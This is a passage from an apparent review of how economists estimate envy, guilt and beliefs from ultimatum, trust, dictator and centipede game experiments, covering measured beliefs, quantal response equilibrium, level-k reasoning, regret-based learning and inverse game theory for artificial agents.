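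For an offer of 150 points, the estimates are γ = 0.31 and φ = −0.14. A proposer with average optimism in the model's reference group would therefore give answers that imply an acceptance rate of about 17% when asked about acceptances and 45% when asked about rejections. The true belief in the model is halfway between them, at 31%. Bellemare and colleagues must assume this symmetry to separate γ from φ using the reports alone. If people report their real expectations more accurately under one wording than the other, the estimated beliefs are wrong.

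Beliefs and preferences may also have common causes. In this experiment a proposer who offered 550 points ended up 100 behind, so envy affected offers as well as answers. Bellemare and colleagues found that optimistic proposers were less envious. (They describe the correlation as negative, but their table of estimates prints it as 0.92 without a minus sign.) Fear of rejection therefore pushes pessimists towards offering 550, while envy pushes them towards 450. An analyst who treated beliefs and envy as unrelated would see pessimists and optimists make fairly similar offers, and would underestimate how much fear of rejection matters.

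The joint model avoids this by letting optimism, envy and guilt be correlated. The likelihood for one proposer is

L = ∫ P(offer | α, β, Q) × P(eight reported beliefs | Q) f(α, β, Q),

where the integral runs over all combinations of envy, guilt and optimism, weighted by how common they are. A proposer's eight answers therefore provide information about their optimism, and through the correlations also about their preferences.

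### What proposers expected

The table compares responders' actual choices with the estimated beliefs of the model's reference group. This group is young women with low education and income who were not in paid work, retired or keeping house. Other groups' beliefs did not differ significantly from theirs. The last two columns show what a proposer who cares only about money would expect to earn from each offer.

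| Offer | Responders who accepted | Estimated belief | Expected earnings at actual rates | Expected earnings at estimated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 11% | 53 | 107 |
| 150 | 15.5% | 31% | 132 | 264 |
| 300 | 31.7% | 42% | 222 | 293 |
| 450 | 93.2% | 54% | 513 | 299 |
| 550 | 91.6% | 59% | 412 | 265 |
| 700 | 68.3% | 49% | 205 | 147 |
| 850 | 58.1% | 44% | 87 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 54.9% | 34% | 0 | 0 |

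Proposers overestimated how often responders would accept low offers and greatly underestimated how often they would accept offers close to half. They correctly expected acceptance to fall for offers well above half, although they had never played before. Older responders were the most likely to reject very generous offers. Only 31% of responders over 54 accepted an offer of all 1,000 points, compared with 87% of those under 35.

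The last two columns show why beliefs matter for the estimates. A selfish proposer who knew the actual acceptance rates would clearly do best by offering 450. With the estimated beliefs, the same proposer would expect to earn nearly the same from offering 300 as from 450, and not much less from 150. But 92% of proposers offered 450 or 550, so a model that uses these beliefs has to attribute more of their behaviour to a dislike of being far ahead.

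### Predicting the dictators

Bellemare and colleagues did not use the dictators' choices to fit the model, so those choices can test it. They predicted the dictators' gifts by keeping the preferences estimated for ultimatum proposers and setting every acceptance probability to one. They then did the same with a model that assumed rational expectations. The table combines their predictions with those in an online appendix, *Supplement to "Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population"* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008).

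| Gift | Actual dictators | Predicted with measured beliefs | Predicted with rational expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| 300 | 10.8% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| 450 | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 550 | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |
| 700 or more | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

The model with measured beliefs predicted too few gifts of 450 and too many of 550, but was otherwise close. The model with rational expectations predicted that two thirds of dictators would keep everything, when only one in 14 did.

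This failure is not visible in the ultimatum offers as a whole. The model with rational expectations predicted that 39.2% of proposers would offer 450 points and 50.6% would offer 550, and 39.3% and 53.1% did. It did worse for the 66 proposers under 35, predicting that 12.3% of them would offer 150 points when only 1.5% did. With measured beliefs, the model predicted 1.8%.

The estimates in the supplement suggest what went wrong. For proposers, the average linear guilt parameter β₁ is 1.31 and the coefficient β₂ on the squared gap is 0.22 with measured beliefs, compared with 3.12 and −2.33 under rational expectations. The rational-expectations estimates imply a strong dislike of being slightly ahead that fades as the gap grows. If we measure squared gaps in thousands of points, which fits the size of the estimates, a dictator with these average values gets a utility of 214 from keeping everything,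 −190 from giving 150 and −174 from giving 300. The model therefore predicts that dictators give either nothing or about half.

Ultimatum offers provide little information about this part of the curve if proposers have rational expectations. Responders almost never accept an offer of zero, so its expected utility is close to zero however much the proposer would enjoy keeping everything. The estimate of β₂ is therefore very imprecise, with a standard error of 1.36. Part of the failure may come from combining rational expectations with a flexible utility function. Measured beliefs help because they differ between people. Some proposers thought that responders would probably accept a low offer and still didn't make one, which is evidence of guilt.

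Responders' parameters changed much less between the two models, since their choices don't depend on beliefs. Their average linear envy parameter was 1.59 with measured beliefs and 1.83 with rational expectations, and their average β₁ was 1.74 and 1.90, respectively.

The dictator test is strong because Bellemare and colleagues predicted the choices of a different group of people, and the wrong assumption about beliefs led to a very large error. But the dictators came from the same panel and chose from the same eight divisions, so the test shows only that the estimates carry over when the risk of rejection disappears.

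The estimates also indicate that different groups made similar offers for different reasons. In simulations, both young, highly educated men and older, less educated men mostly offered close to half in the ultimatum game. The younger men offered much less in the dictator game, which suggests that they had mainly been avoiding rejection, whereas the older men's offers reflected a strong dislike of inequality.

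### Responders' expectations and perceived intentions

Beliefs can matter to responders too if they care about why a proposer made an offer. *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2007) compared 324 responders in the normal ultimatum game with 255 responders whose offers came from a computer that drew one of the eight divisions at random. In the computer version, a proposer still received the rest of the money but did not choose the offer. The payoffs were the same in both games, so inequity aversion alone would produce the same answers.

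Responders accepted low offers more often when a computer drew them than when a proposer chose them. They accepted 300 points in 49.0% of cases from the computer and 31.7% from a proposer. For an offer of zero, the rates were 18.8% and 5.3%. Most responders still refused very low offers from the computer, which suggests that they disliked unequal payoffs even when nobody had intended the inequality.

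To separate the two motives, Bellemare and colleagues gave a responder who is behind by g the utility

xᵢ − αg in the random game, and

xᵢ − (α + ι)g in the normal game,

where ι is the additional dislike of being behind because of a proposer's choice. A similar term adds to β when the responder is ahead. The comparison avoids having to ask responders about their second-order beliefs, which are hard to measure. It measures how much perceived intentions matter without testing any particular theory of reciprocity.

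The average α was 1.89 and the average ι was 0.38. An analyst who used only the normal game would therefore estimate an average envy of about 2.27, a fifth higher than the dislike of unequal payoffs alone. Young and highly educated people responded more to the intentions behind generous offers, which they saw as kind. In this group, ι for offers above half averaged −1.17, compared with −0.16 in the whole sample.

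After making their decisions, responders in the normal game also estimated how many out of 100 proposers would make each offer. About 80% of them thought that 450 or 550 was the most likely offer. Bellemare and colleagues let ι depend on the probability q that an offer would be as low as the actual one or lower. For young, non-working women with low education and income, the reference group in this study, the estimate is

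ι = 0.89 − 6.16q.

Such a responder adds 0.89 to her envy parameter if she thinks nobody would offer so little, and 0.28 if she thinks 10% of proposers would. The addition falls to zero at about 15%, and above that she is more forgiving than she would be towards a computer. The effect was weaker among older people. For those aged 35 to 54, a fall of ten percentage points in q raised ι by 0.22 instead of 0.62.

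In a simulation, Bellemare and colleagues replaced responders' reported expectations with very pessimistic ones, in which 40% of proposers offered nothing and the rest offered at most 450. Most low offers then seemed relatively generous, and predicted acceptance rates rose above those in the random game. This suggests that an offer that angers people in a group that expects fair treatment can provoke very little anger in a group that doesn't.

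The estimates don't prove that expectations cause anger, because the researchers measured expectations without changing them. People who expect fair offers may be more easily offended for other reasons. However, a more general version of the model, in which expectations could depend on responders' observed and unobserved characteristics, gave very similar results. In the random game, the computer chose each division with a known chance of one in eight. Low offers there were unintentional, but they were probably also less surprising, so ι may partly measure disappointment rather than a judgement about intentions.

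### Eighteen games with paid belief questions

The Dutch proposers each made a single offer, so the analyst could learn about one person's preferences only by comparing them with others. Van Leeuwen and Alger collected many more choices per person in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2023; journal version 2024). They had 136 participants at Tilburg University play six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, the same three types of game that Lu and colleagues later gave to GPT-4o. The games were small. In one ultimatum game, the proposer could offer 50 points each or a split of 80 and 20, and a rejection left each player with 10.

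For each game, participants stated what they would do in every situation, as first mover and as second mover. They then estimated how others would act in each one. At the end, the experimenters paid them for their actions in one randomly drawn game and for the accuracy of their beliefs in another. If the same game had counted for both, a participant could have insured against a bad outcome by predicting it.

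They paid for beliefs with a quadratic scoring rule. In its usual form, a participant who reports the probability r loses an amount proportional to (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p therefore expects to lose

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest at r = p, so honesty pays best. That argument assumes that people maximise their expected earnings. Risk-averse people do better by moving their reports towards 50%, because this evens out what they receive, and 83% of participants were risk-averse according to their choices between lotteries.

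Van Leeuwen and Alger put the reported beliefs directly into the utility function described earlier, which includes envy, guilt and a Kantian weight. They applied the logit rule to complete strategies. A strategy in the prisoner's dilemma specifies three choices, so there are eight possible strategies. They also estimated mixture models with two or three types of people. The main results exclude 24 participants who had at least one parameter estimate above 2 or below −2, but including them gives similar values.

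| Group | Share of people | Envy α | Guilt β | Kantian weight κ | Always defects in the prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 57% |
| Two types: first | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Two types: second | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 84% |
| Three types: first | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 51% |
| Three types: second | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 10% |
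| Three types: third | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 84% |

The types differ mainly in guilt. People with no guilt seldom cooperated, and in the trust games they usually neither invested nor returned money. One statistical criterion favours two types and another favours three, but neither mixture contains a purely selfish type. But when van Leeuwen and Alger chose the best model for each participant separately, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, pure self-interest was the best model for 19% of them. The best model included β for 69% of participants and κ for only 19%, though a weight of 0.1 is hard to detect with 18 games per person.

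The estimate of envy, α, depends on whether the model contains the Kantian weight, κ. Without κ, α falls from 0.16 to 0.06 and β rises from 0.24 to 0.32. An ultimatum game with a split of 85 and 15 shows how this happens. Accepting gives the responder 15 instead of 10 but leaves them 70 behind the proposer, so a responder motivated only by money and envy rejects if α is above 5/70 = 0.07. 81% of participants accepted, which suggests α is low.

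Suppose someone would propose the unequal split and has a Kantian weight κ of 0.1. If everyone proposed and accepted this split, each person would earn 50 on average over the two roles. If everyone proposed it and rejected it, each would earn 10. The Kantian term therefore adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 points in favour of accepting. At α = 0.16, envy subtracts 2.8 points if the person thinks half of proposers choose the unequal split, so the person accepts. Without κ, the model can fit the same acceptance only with a lower α. Including κ improves the fit, but when van Leeuwen and Alger predicted each game from the other 17 using individual estimates, it raised the share of correct predictions only from 55.2% to 55.5%.

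The estimate of guilt is just as sensitive to the assumption about risk. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of money, a form of risk aversion, the estimate of β for the whole group fell from 0.24 to −0.01 and κ rose from 0.10 to 0.20. The model with this assumption fitted the choices better. Measuring beliefs therefore isn't enough to tell guilty proposers from risk-averse ones.

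Assuming rational expectations instead of using reported beliefs changed the estimates to α = 0.41, β = 0.00 and κ = 0.27, and fitted the choices worse. In the two-type model, 44% of people now seemed strongly spiteful, with α = 1.02 and β = −0.65. Unlike in the Dutch experiment, average beliefs were fairly accurate. For instance, participants expected 42% of first movers in the trust games to invest, and 44% did. Rational expectations probably did worse here because it ignores differences between people.

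In one trust game, both players keep 30 if the first mover doesn't invest. If the first mover invests, the second mover can either give both players 70 or take 80 and leave the first mover with 20. About 51% of second movers shared the money, so investing brought

0.51 × 70 + 0.49 × 20 = 45.5

on average. A selfish person who knew this would invest. An analyst who assumes rational expectations has to explain a refusal by something like envy, which would need to be above 0.53. But someone who thinks that only 10% of second movers share expects to earn 25 from investing, and can refuse out of self-interest alone.

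### How far to trust the answers

The Dutch proposers and responders had no financial reason to think carefully about their answers. Bellemare and colleagues defend not paying for accuracy by citing two earlier studies, by Friedman and Massaro and by Sonnemans and Offerman, in which such payments did not significantly change the beliefs people reported. Measured beliefs also fitted choices better than rational expectations did in both the Dutch experiment, which didn't pay for accuracy, and the Tilburg experiment, which did, so lack of payment doesn't seem to be the main problem.

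Framing and careless answers may be more serious problems. The Dutch estimates imply that the wording of the question shifted the reported probability that an offer of zero would be accepted by up to 32 percentage points. The random error in a single answer had a standard deviation of about 25 points, compared with 18 points for lasting differences in optimism between people. Bellemare and colleagues model both the framing effect and the random error, whereas van Leeuwen and Alger treat each reported probability as the participant's exact belief. If their participants' answers were noisy too, some of that noise will have affected the estimates of α, β and κ, although paying participants for accuracy may have reduced the noise.

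People may also assume that others would do what they do themselves, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. For example, someone who would return money in a trust game may overestimate how many others would. This isn't a problem for estimation if the person holds that belief and acts on it. Van Leeuwen and Alger point out that any such bias enters the model through the participant's beliefs, and the Kantian term doesn't depend on those. But if people expect others to resemble them more than they report, the estimate of κ could reflect the difference.

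It would be worse if people invented beliefs to justify their choices. A proposer who offered 450 out of fairness might say afterwards that responders would have refused anything less, and the analyst would then mistake fairness for caution. In both experiments, people reported their beliefs after choosing, so this could have happened in either. The best evidence against it comes from the Dutch dictators. If many fair-minded proposers had invented such beliefs, the model would have underestimated guilt and predicted too many selfish dictators, but it did not. Van Leeuwen and Alger had no dictator game with which to check this.

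Bellemare and colleagues cite an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter that offers further evidence that stated beliefs guide choices. In repeated two-player games, participants' choices were more often the best response to the beliefs they stated than to beliefs inferred from past play.

Asking about beliefs can also change how people play, because it makes them think about the other player. Van Leeuwen and Alger cite three studies of this effect in public goods games, in which people contribute to a common fund. Croson found that belief questions lowered contributions, Gächter and Renner found that they raised them, and Wilcox and Feltovich found no effect. The Dutch experiment avoids the problem because each proposer made one choice before seeing any belief question. In Tilburg, participants answered belief questions after every game, so the questions could have influenced all games but the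 first. The random order of the games keeps this from distorting comparisons between them, but the questions may still have raised or lowered cooperation overall.

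## Estimation with assumed beliefs: equilibrium, limited reasoning and learning

Most bargaining experiments don't ask players about their beliefs, so to learn from offers, investments and other first moves, an analyst needs a theory of what the players expected. The analyst can assume rational expectations, or derive beliefs from the players' preferences, from a few steps of reasoning, or from what players saw in earlier rounds. Kline (2018), in *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*, warns that if the analyst assumes the wrong theory of how players choose, the model is misspecified and its results are less credible.

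### Quantal response equilibrium

In quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose with some noise, usually according to the logit rule, and each player's beliefs equal the others' choice probabilities. The analyst can calculate these beliefs without observed frequencies, because the preferences and the noise parameter λ determine how often a responder would accept each offer. In sequential games, the calculation starts with the last move and works backward.

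In an invented two-stage game, the first player offers 50 or 30 out of 100 points. If the second player refuses, the pie shrinks to 40 points, and the second player offers 20 or 10 of the 40. If the first player refuses that offer, both get nothing. Both players have α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 10.

In the last move, accepting 20 out of 40 is worth 20 to the first player, who therefore accepts with probability 0.88. Accepting 10 is worth 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, so the first player accepts half the time. For the second player, offering 20 is worth 0.88 × 20 = 17.6, and offering 10 is worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, because guilt lowers the value of keeping 30 points by 5. By the logit rule, the second player offers 20 with probability 0.63. On average, the second stage is worth 15.7 to the second player and 11.0 to the first.

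In the first stage, the second player compares each offer with 15.7 instead of zero. Accepting 50 is worth 50, and accepting 30 is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so the second player accepts these offers with probabilities 0.97 and 0.36. To the first player, offering 50 is worth about 49 and offering 30 about 29, so the first player offers 50 in 88% of cases. The table compares this result with the result for two equally noisy players who care only about money.

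| First-stage choice | α = β = 0 | α = 0.5, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Second player accepts 30 | 73% | 36% |
| Second player accepts 50 | 95% | 97% |
| First player offers 50 | 36% | 88% |

The analyst estimates the parameters by repeating the calculation for many values of α, β and λ and keeping those that make the observed choices most likely. Offers now help to estimate envy as well as guilt, because the first player's beliefs depend on the second player's α. But if real proposers expect more rejections than they would get, as the Dutch proposers did, the analyst will attribute their caution to the wrong parameter.

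Goeree and Holt fitted inequity aversion in this way to two-stage bargaining. They gave the players unequal fixed payments to separate fairness from random errors, since both weaken the link between offers and the remaining pie. The invented amounts below show how the design works for a first-stage pie of $10.

| Pie after a rejection | Fixed payment to first player | Fixed payment to second player | Offer if both care only about money | Offer that equalises earnings |
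|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $6 | $0 | $2 | $8 |
| $5 | $3 | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| $8 | $0 | $6 | $8 | $2 |

The fixed payments don't change what a player who cares only about money would offer, which still rises with the remaining pie, while the offer that equalises earnings falls as the pie grows. In the experiment, offers fell as the remaining pie grew. Noise can flatten a rising relation, but it gives little reason to expect a clearly falling one. Goeree and Holt's estimates of envy, guilt and the logit error were all statistically significant, and the fitted model reproduced the negative relation.

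The direction of the effect is good evidence for a concern about fairness, since it doesn't depend on the details of the model. But the sizes of the estimated parameters depend on the assumption that first players knew how often others would reject. Goeree and colleagues quote an experimentalist on such models: "I like the QR but not the E." They accept that equilibrium beliefs may be implausible when players haven't had a chance to learn, and they mention evidence that people underestimate how sophisticated others are. A proposer who thinks responders are noisier than they are would overestimate how often they accept low offers and underestimate how often they accept fair ones, which is the pattern in the Dutch beliefs.

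Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok raised a different objection in 2008, proving that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a game if the errors can take any form. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 2. The error on the better option is always zero, and the error on the worse one is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. Both errors average zero, yet the player picks the worse option 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that this can't happen if the errors on all options are independent and have the same distribution, as the logit rule assumes, because a player then chooses the better of two options at least half the time. Using the same parameters for several versions of a game, as Goeree and Holt did, restricts the predictions further.

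Varied behaviour in an equilibrium model can come from private information as well as from noise. Ramsay and Signorino (2009), in *A Statistical Model of the Ultimatum Game*, derive an estimator for ultimatum bargaining in which players have private information about their own values. They assume the players are in equilibrium and use simulations to compare their estimator with standard regression models.

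### Limited reasoning and the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players alternate between turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passes. McKelvey and Palfrey ran a version with four turns in 1992. The payoffs are in cents, and if both players always pass, the first gets 640 and the second 160. The table shows their results alongside an equilibrium that Goeree and colleagues report for players whose choices are noisy and who care only about money.

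| Turn | Player | Payoffs from taking (first, second) | Players who took | Noisy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 40, 10 | 7% | 16% |
| 2 | Second | 20, 80 | 38% | 27% |
| 3 | First | 160, 40 | 64% | 37% |
| 4 | Second | 80, 320 | 75% | 69% |

By backward induction, a first player who cares only about their own money takes immediately. Passing therefore looks like altruism, and some altruists would pass every time. A player who puts a weight of 7/9 on their own money and 2/9 on the other player's is just willing to pass even on the last turn, because 7 × 160 + 2 × 640 equals 7 × 320 + 2 × 80.

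But passing can also earn a player more than taking. On the third turn, taking brings the first player 160 cents. Since a quarter of second players pass on the last turn, passing brings 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 640 = 220 cents on average. A selfish first player who knew this would pass. Only the choice on the last turn doesn't depend on beliefs about the other player, and passing then gives up 160 cents for certain. In the equilibrium in the table, these passes count as errors, although altruism would explain them too.

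The noisy equilibrium uses a version of Luce's rule that raises each payoff to a power, here 1.16. Choices then depend on the ratio of payoffs, so players don't become more precise just because the amounts double at each turn. The equilibrium reproduces the rise in taking from turn to turn, but it predicts much less taking on the third turn than McKelvey and Palfrey observed.

Level-k models drop the assumption that beliefs are correct. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players take with probability one half on each turn, selfish players at higher levels behave as follows in the four-turn game.

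| Level | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always passes | Takes on turn 4 |
| 2 | Takes on turn 3 | Takes on turn 4 |
| 3 | Takes on turn 3 | Takes on turn 2 |
| 4 | Takes on turn 1 | Takes on turn 2 |

A selfish level-1 first player thus makes the same choices as a strong altruist. To tell such types apart, *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) uses 16 centipede games in which the main theories make different predictions. The total payoff grows from turn to turn in some games and stays constant, shrinks or varies in others. If the total is constant, for example, someone who wants to maximise it has no reason to prefer passing to taking. Participants stated a plan for every game and received no feedback until the end, so they could not learn from others or build a reputation.

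Iriberri and colleagues fitted a mixture of types to choices in centipede games. The types included players who follow backward induction, altruists, level-k players and players in quantal response equilibrium. Another type was rational but believed that a few other players always pass. In most of the games, only about 10% of participants ended the game on the first turn. Level-k reasoning and quantal response equilibrium explained most of the choices that departed from backward induction, each for different participants, while social preferences explained very few. The mixture also predicted choices in centipede games not used to fit it.

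This is a reason not to infer altruism from cooperative first moves, but it doesn't show that social preferences are unimportant in bargaining. Each participant is assigned the type that best fits their choices, so someone who makes mistakes and is also mildly altruistic may be classified as simply noisy. Centipede games also don't let players give up money to reject an unfair division, so they provide little evidence about envy.

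In the ultimatum game, limited reasoning alone explains neither the offers nor the rejections. A selfish level-1 proposer who thinks that responders accept any offer half the time would offer nothing. A selfish level-2 proposer would expect responders to accept any positive amount, and would offer the smallest one. Most people offer far more. Wrong guesses about the proposer can't explain rejections, because responders know the offer when they choose. The analyst has to assume noise or a preference for something other than money.

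Estimating preferences and levels of reasoning together is possible but requires much more data. Kline estimates how people reason by assuming that their utilities are known, which reverses the usual approach in bargaining studies. Even then, each participant must play several games, because data from one game may not distinguish a population in which half the people always use one rule and half always use another from one in which everyone switches between the two. If people might use any rule at all, no amount of data is enough, because infinitely many rules fit the observed games and differ in all others.

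Kline applied his method to an experiment in which pairs of people guessed numbers. He estimates that the most common type made up about 44% of participants and mixed several ways of reasoning. About half of the choices by people of this type could be anything the game allowed, and another 31% were best responses to some belief about the other player, which could be any possible belief. Level-k reasoning and equilibrium play together accounted for only about 21% of their choices. Classifying each person as a single level may therefore make people look more consistent than they are.

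### Learning from earlier rounds

Which theory fits players' choices depends on how much the players have learned. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Capra and others in which two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sold one unit, and the other sold a fraction of a unit at that same lower price. Without noise, the only equilibrium price is 60, because each seller gains by undercutting the other.

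When the higher-priced seller sold 0.8 units, the average price was 121. Selfish sellers who make errors can produce prices this high, because one seller's high price makes it less risky for the other to charge more. Quantal response equilibrium, with a noise parameter from a different game, predicted an average of 128. When the higher-priced seller sold only 0.2 units, prices began at about 88, close to the level-1 prediction of 90, and then fell as sellers undercut one another. A learning model reproduced this decline by assuming that sellers first consider all prices equally likely and then give more weight to those they see.

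A learning model of this kind lets an analyst calculate what each player believed in each round, provided the model is right. A weaker assumption requires only that players eventually do well. Let aₜ be a player's move in round t and bₜ the other player's. The player's average regret over T rounds is

R = maxₐ (1/T) Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

which compares the utility the player got with what they would have got from the best single move in every round. A player satisfies the no-regret condition if R approaches zero, or falls below it, as T grows. In a finite number of rounds, the analyst instead assumes that R is no larger than some small amount ε.

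Suppose a proposer plays 100 rounds of the ultimatum game with responders who state in every round which offers they would accept. The responders would accept 50 out of 100 points in all rounds and 40 in 90 of them. If the proposer always offers 50, they earn 50 per round and would have got 0.9(60 − 20β) from always offering 40. Their regret is therefore at least 4 − 18β, and since it is at most ε,

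β ≥ (4 − ε)/18.

With no regret, β must be at least 0.22. If the analyst allows an average regret of 2 points, the bound falls to 0.11. For a proposer who always offers 40 instead, the same calculation gives β ≤ (4 + ε)/18, or at most 0.33 if ε = 2. Regret limits β to a range but doesn't fix its value. The analyst doesn't need to know what the proposer believed in any round, but does need the responders' full answers to work out what other offers would have earned.

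With common learning algorithms, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the bound on average regret halves when the rounds quadruple. Human players are not guaranteed to stay within this bound. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, cites an experiment in which players' choices only partly fitted the assumption that they minimise regret. She therefore also considers quantal regret, which assumes only that people are more likely to choose moves with lower regret.

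Noti compared these methods on games that people had played repeatedly for money. Each player had two moves, which gave eight payoffs per game. She hid one payoff at a time, estimated it from how often the players chose each move, and compared the estimate with the true amount. Under quantal response equilibrium, this takes a single formula. Let x be the hidden payoff from playing Up when the other player plays Left, b the payoff from Up against Right, and d the expected payoff from Down. If the players choose Up with frequency p and Left with frequency q, then

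x = [d − (1 − q)b + λ ln(p/(1 − p))] / q.

Dividing by q makes the estimate unreliable if the other player rarely plays Left. At q = 0.1, an error of 1 in the numerator shifts x by 10.

Quantal response equilibrium and three other equilibrium models that allow for human mistakes gave more accurate estimates than Nash equilibrium, in which everyone always chooses the best response. The estimates from these four models were close to the true payoff more often than those from quantal regret, but they also had more large errors, so quantal regret had the lower mean squared error. Noti's test treats the money payoff as the correct answer. If participants also cared about what the other player earned, a method that measured their utilities perfectly would still appear inaccurate.

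### Updating beliefs about another player

A proposer who plays repeatedly with the same responder can learn about that responder's preferences. Bayes' rule describes how a careful proposer would do so. Suppose a proposer initially thinks that the responder's α is 0, 0.5, 1 or 4 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, as in Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, and that λ is 10. The responder then rejects an offer of 30 points out of 100.

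| α | Probability before | Chance of rejecting 30 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Each probability in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of all four products, which is 0.41. The proposer now thinks that the responder would accept an offer of 40 with probability 0.69, down from 0.85. A selfish proposer does best by offering 40 before the rejection and 50 after it. An analyst who ignored this learning might conclude that the proposer had become more generous.

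The analyst also has to assume what the proposer believed at the start, how noisy the proposer thought the responder's choices were, and whether the proposer suspected a bluff. If responders reject low offers to get better ones later, the proposer should infer less about α from a rejection.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, fitted a model of Bayesian updating to a simpler situation. Participants met the same partner repeatedly and took turns choosing and predicting. The chooser picked one of two allocations, which gave each person between 1 and 5 units. The predictor guessed the choice and then saw it. The predictor had no other move in that round, so the chooser had no immediate reason to worry about their response.

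The model gives a predictor an initial distribution over the weights the chooser puts on their own payoff, the other's payoff, being behind and being ahead. Other parameters describe how sensitivity grows with the size of the payoffs and how noisy the choices are. After each choice, the model updates the probability of every combination of weights, as in the table above. With nine values for each of seven parameters, there would be nearly 4.8 million combinations. Stanley and colleagues therefore used a weighted sample of combinations for their largest models. In simulations, the results closely matched those of the full calculation.

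The model predicted participants' guesses better than non-Bayesian models, both for artificial choosers with known preferences and for human choosers. It also outperformed over 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few types, such as selfish or generous, so participants seem to have placed others on a continuous scale.

Because participants both chose and predicted, Stanley and colleagues could estimate their preferences separately from their beliefs about others' preferences. Most people gave a stranger's payoff a positive weight, but weighted their own about nine times as much. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, but predictors initially expected the opposite. If proposers make the same mistake in bargaining, they will overestimate how often responders reject offers out of envy. An analyst who assumes that proposers' beliefs are correct will then misinterpret their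 offers.

The noise parameter for predictors combines how random they think the chooser is with how random their own guesses are, because there were too few games to estimate the two separately. The experiment was also designed to exclude intentions and retaliation, so the results don't show that people update in the same way after a rejected offer.

### Recovering the payoffs of artificial agents

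Computer scientists call a similar problem inverse game theory. They observe how agents play and look for the payoffs that would make this play an equilibrium. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that if every outcome is worth zero to every agent, no agent can gain by changing its move, so all play is an equilibrium. The analyst therefore has to restrict the payoffs to a formula with unknown parameters θ.

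Goktas and colleagues turn the search into a contest between two procedures. One selects θ to make the observed play x look as close to an equilibrium as possible, and the other looks for the most profitable changes of move:

min over θ of max over y of Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(x; θ)].

Here yᵢ is an alternative move for agent i, and x₋ᵢ is what the other agents did. If the result is zero, no agent could have gained by deviating, and θ is one possible explanation of the play. Goktas and colleagues prove that, for a large class of games, the method's computing time grows only moderately with the size of the game. They used it to recover buyers' valuations in simulated markets and to predict Spanish electricity prices, where it outperformed a standard forecasting model.

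Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, avoid quantal response equilibrium because it is hard to compute in general. In one of their two methods, each agent instead acts as if the other will repeat its last move, and responds with logit noise. Over time, the frequencies of the possible combinations of moves stabilize, and the analyst finds the payoffs that best match these frequencies. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues tested their methods on artificial games and simulated traffic.

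Most of this work estimates how much an agent values each outcome without asking whether that value comes from the agent's own gains or someone else's. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues make utility a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, and mention social preference as one possible feature. The Fehr-Schmidt model fits this form if the features are the agent's own money, how far it is behind and how far it is ahead, with weights of 1, −α and −β. Fixing the first weight at 1 also rules out the solution in which all weights are zero. The analyst must know what each outcome pays every agent, and needs games in which the gaps between payoffs vary separately from the agent's own money. Including reciprocity would also require features that describe the available offers or what the agent expected.

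An analyst who can only watch may never see the choices that would reveal a preference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, show that an outsider can learn more about preferences by paying agents to choose particular moves. They assume that the agents' learning satisfies the no-regret condition, but not that the agents are in equilibrium.

To learn an agent's utility, Zhang and colleagues have the principal play a game against it. The agent tries to maximise its utility plus the payment, and the principal sets payments to keep that total low. In the only equilibrium, the payments exactly offset the differences in utility between the agent's moves, so the average payments over many rounds reveal those differences. Raising the payment for a move until the agent switches to it fails because a learning agent also responds to past payments. The amount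 at which it switches may therefore not reflect its current incentives. With several agents, the principal also sends them signals so that it can study one agent at a time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds required grows as a power of the number of possible combinations of moves. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many rounds. An agent's behaviour reveals only how it ranks its own moves given what the others do, so the principal can't learn how much the agent would like the others to act differently.

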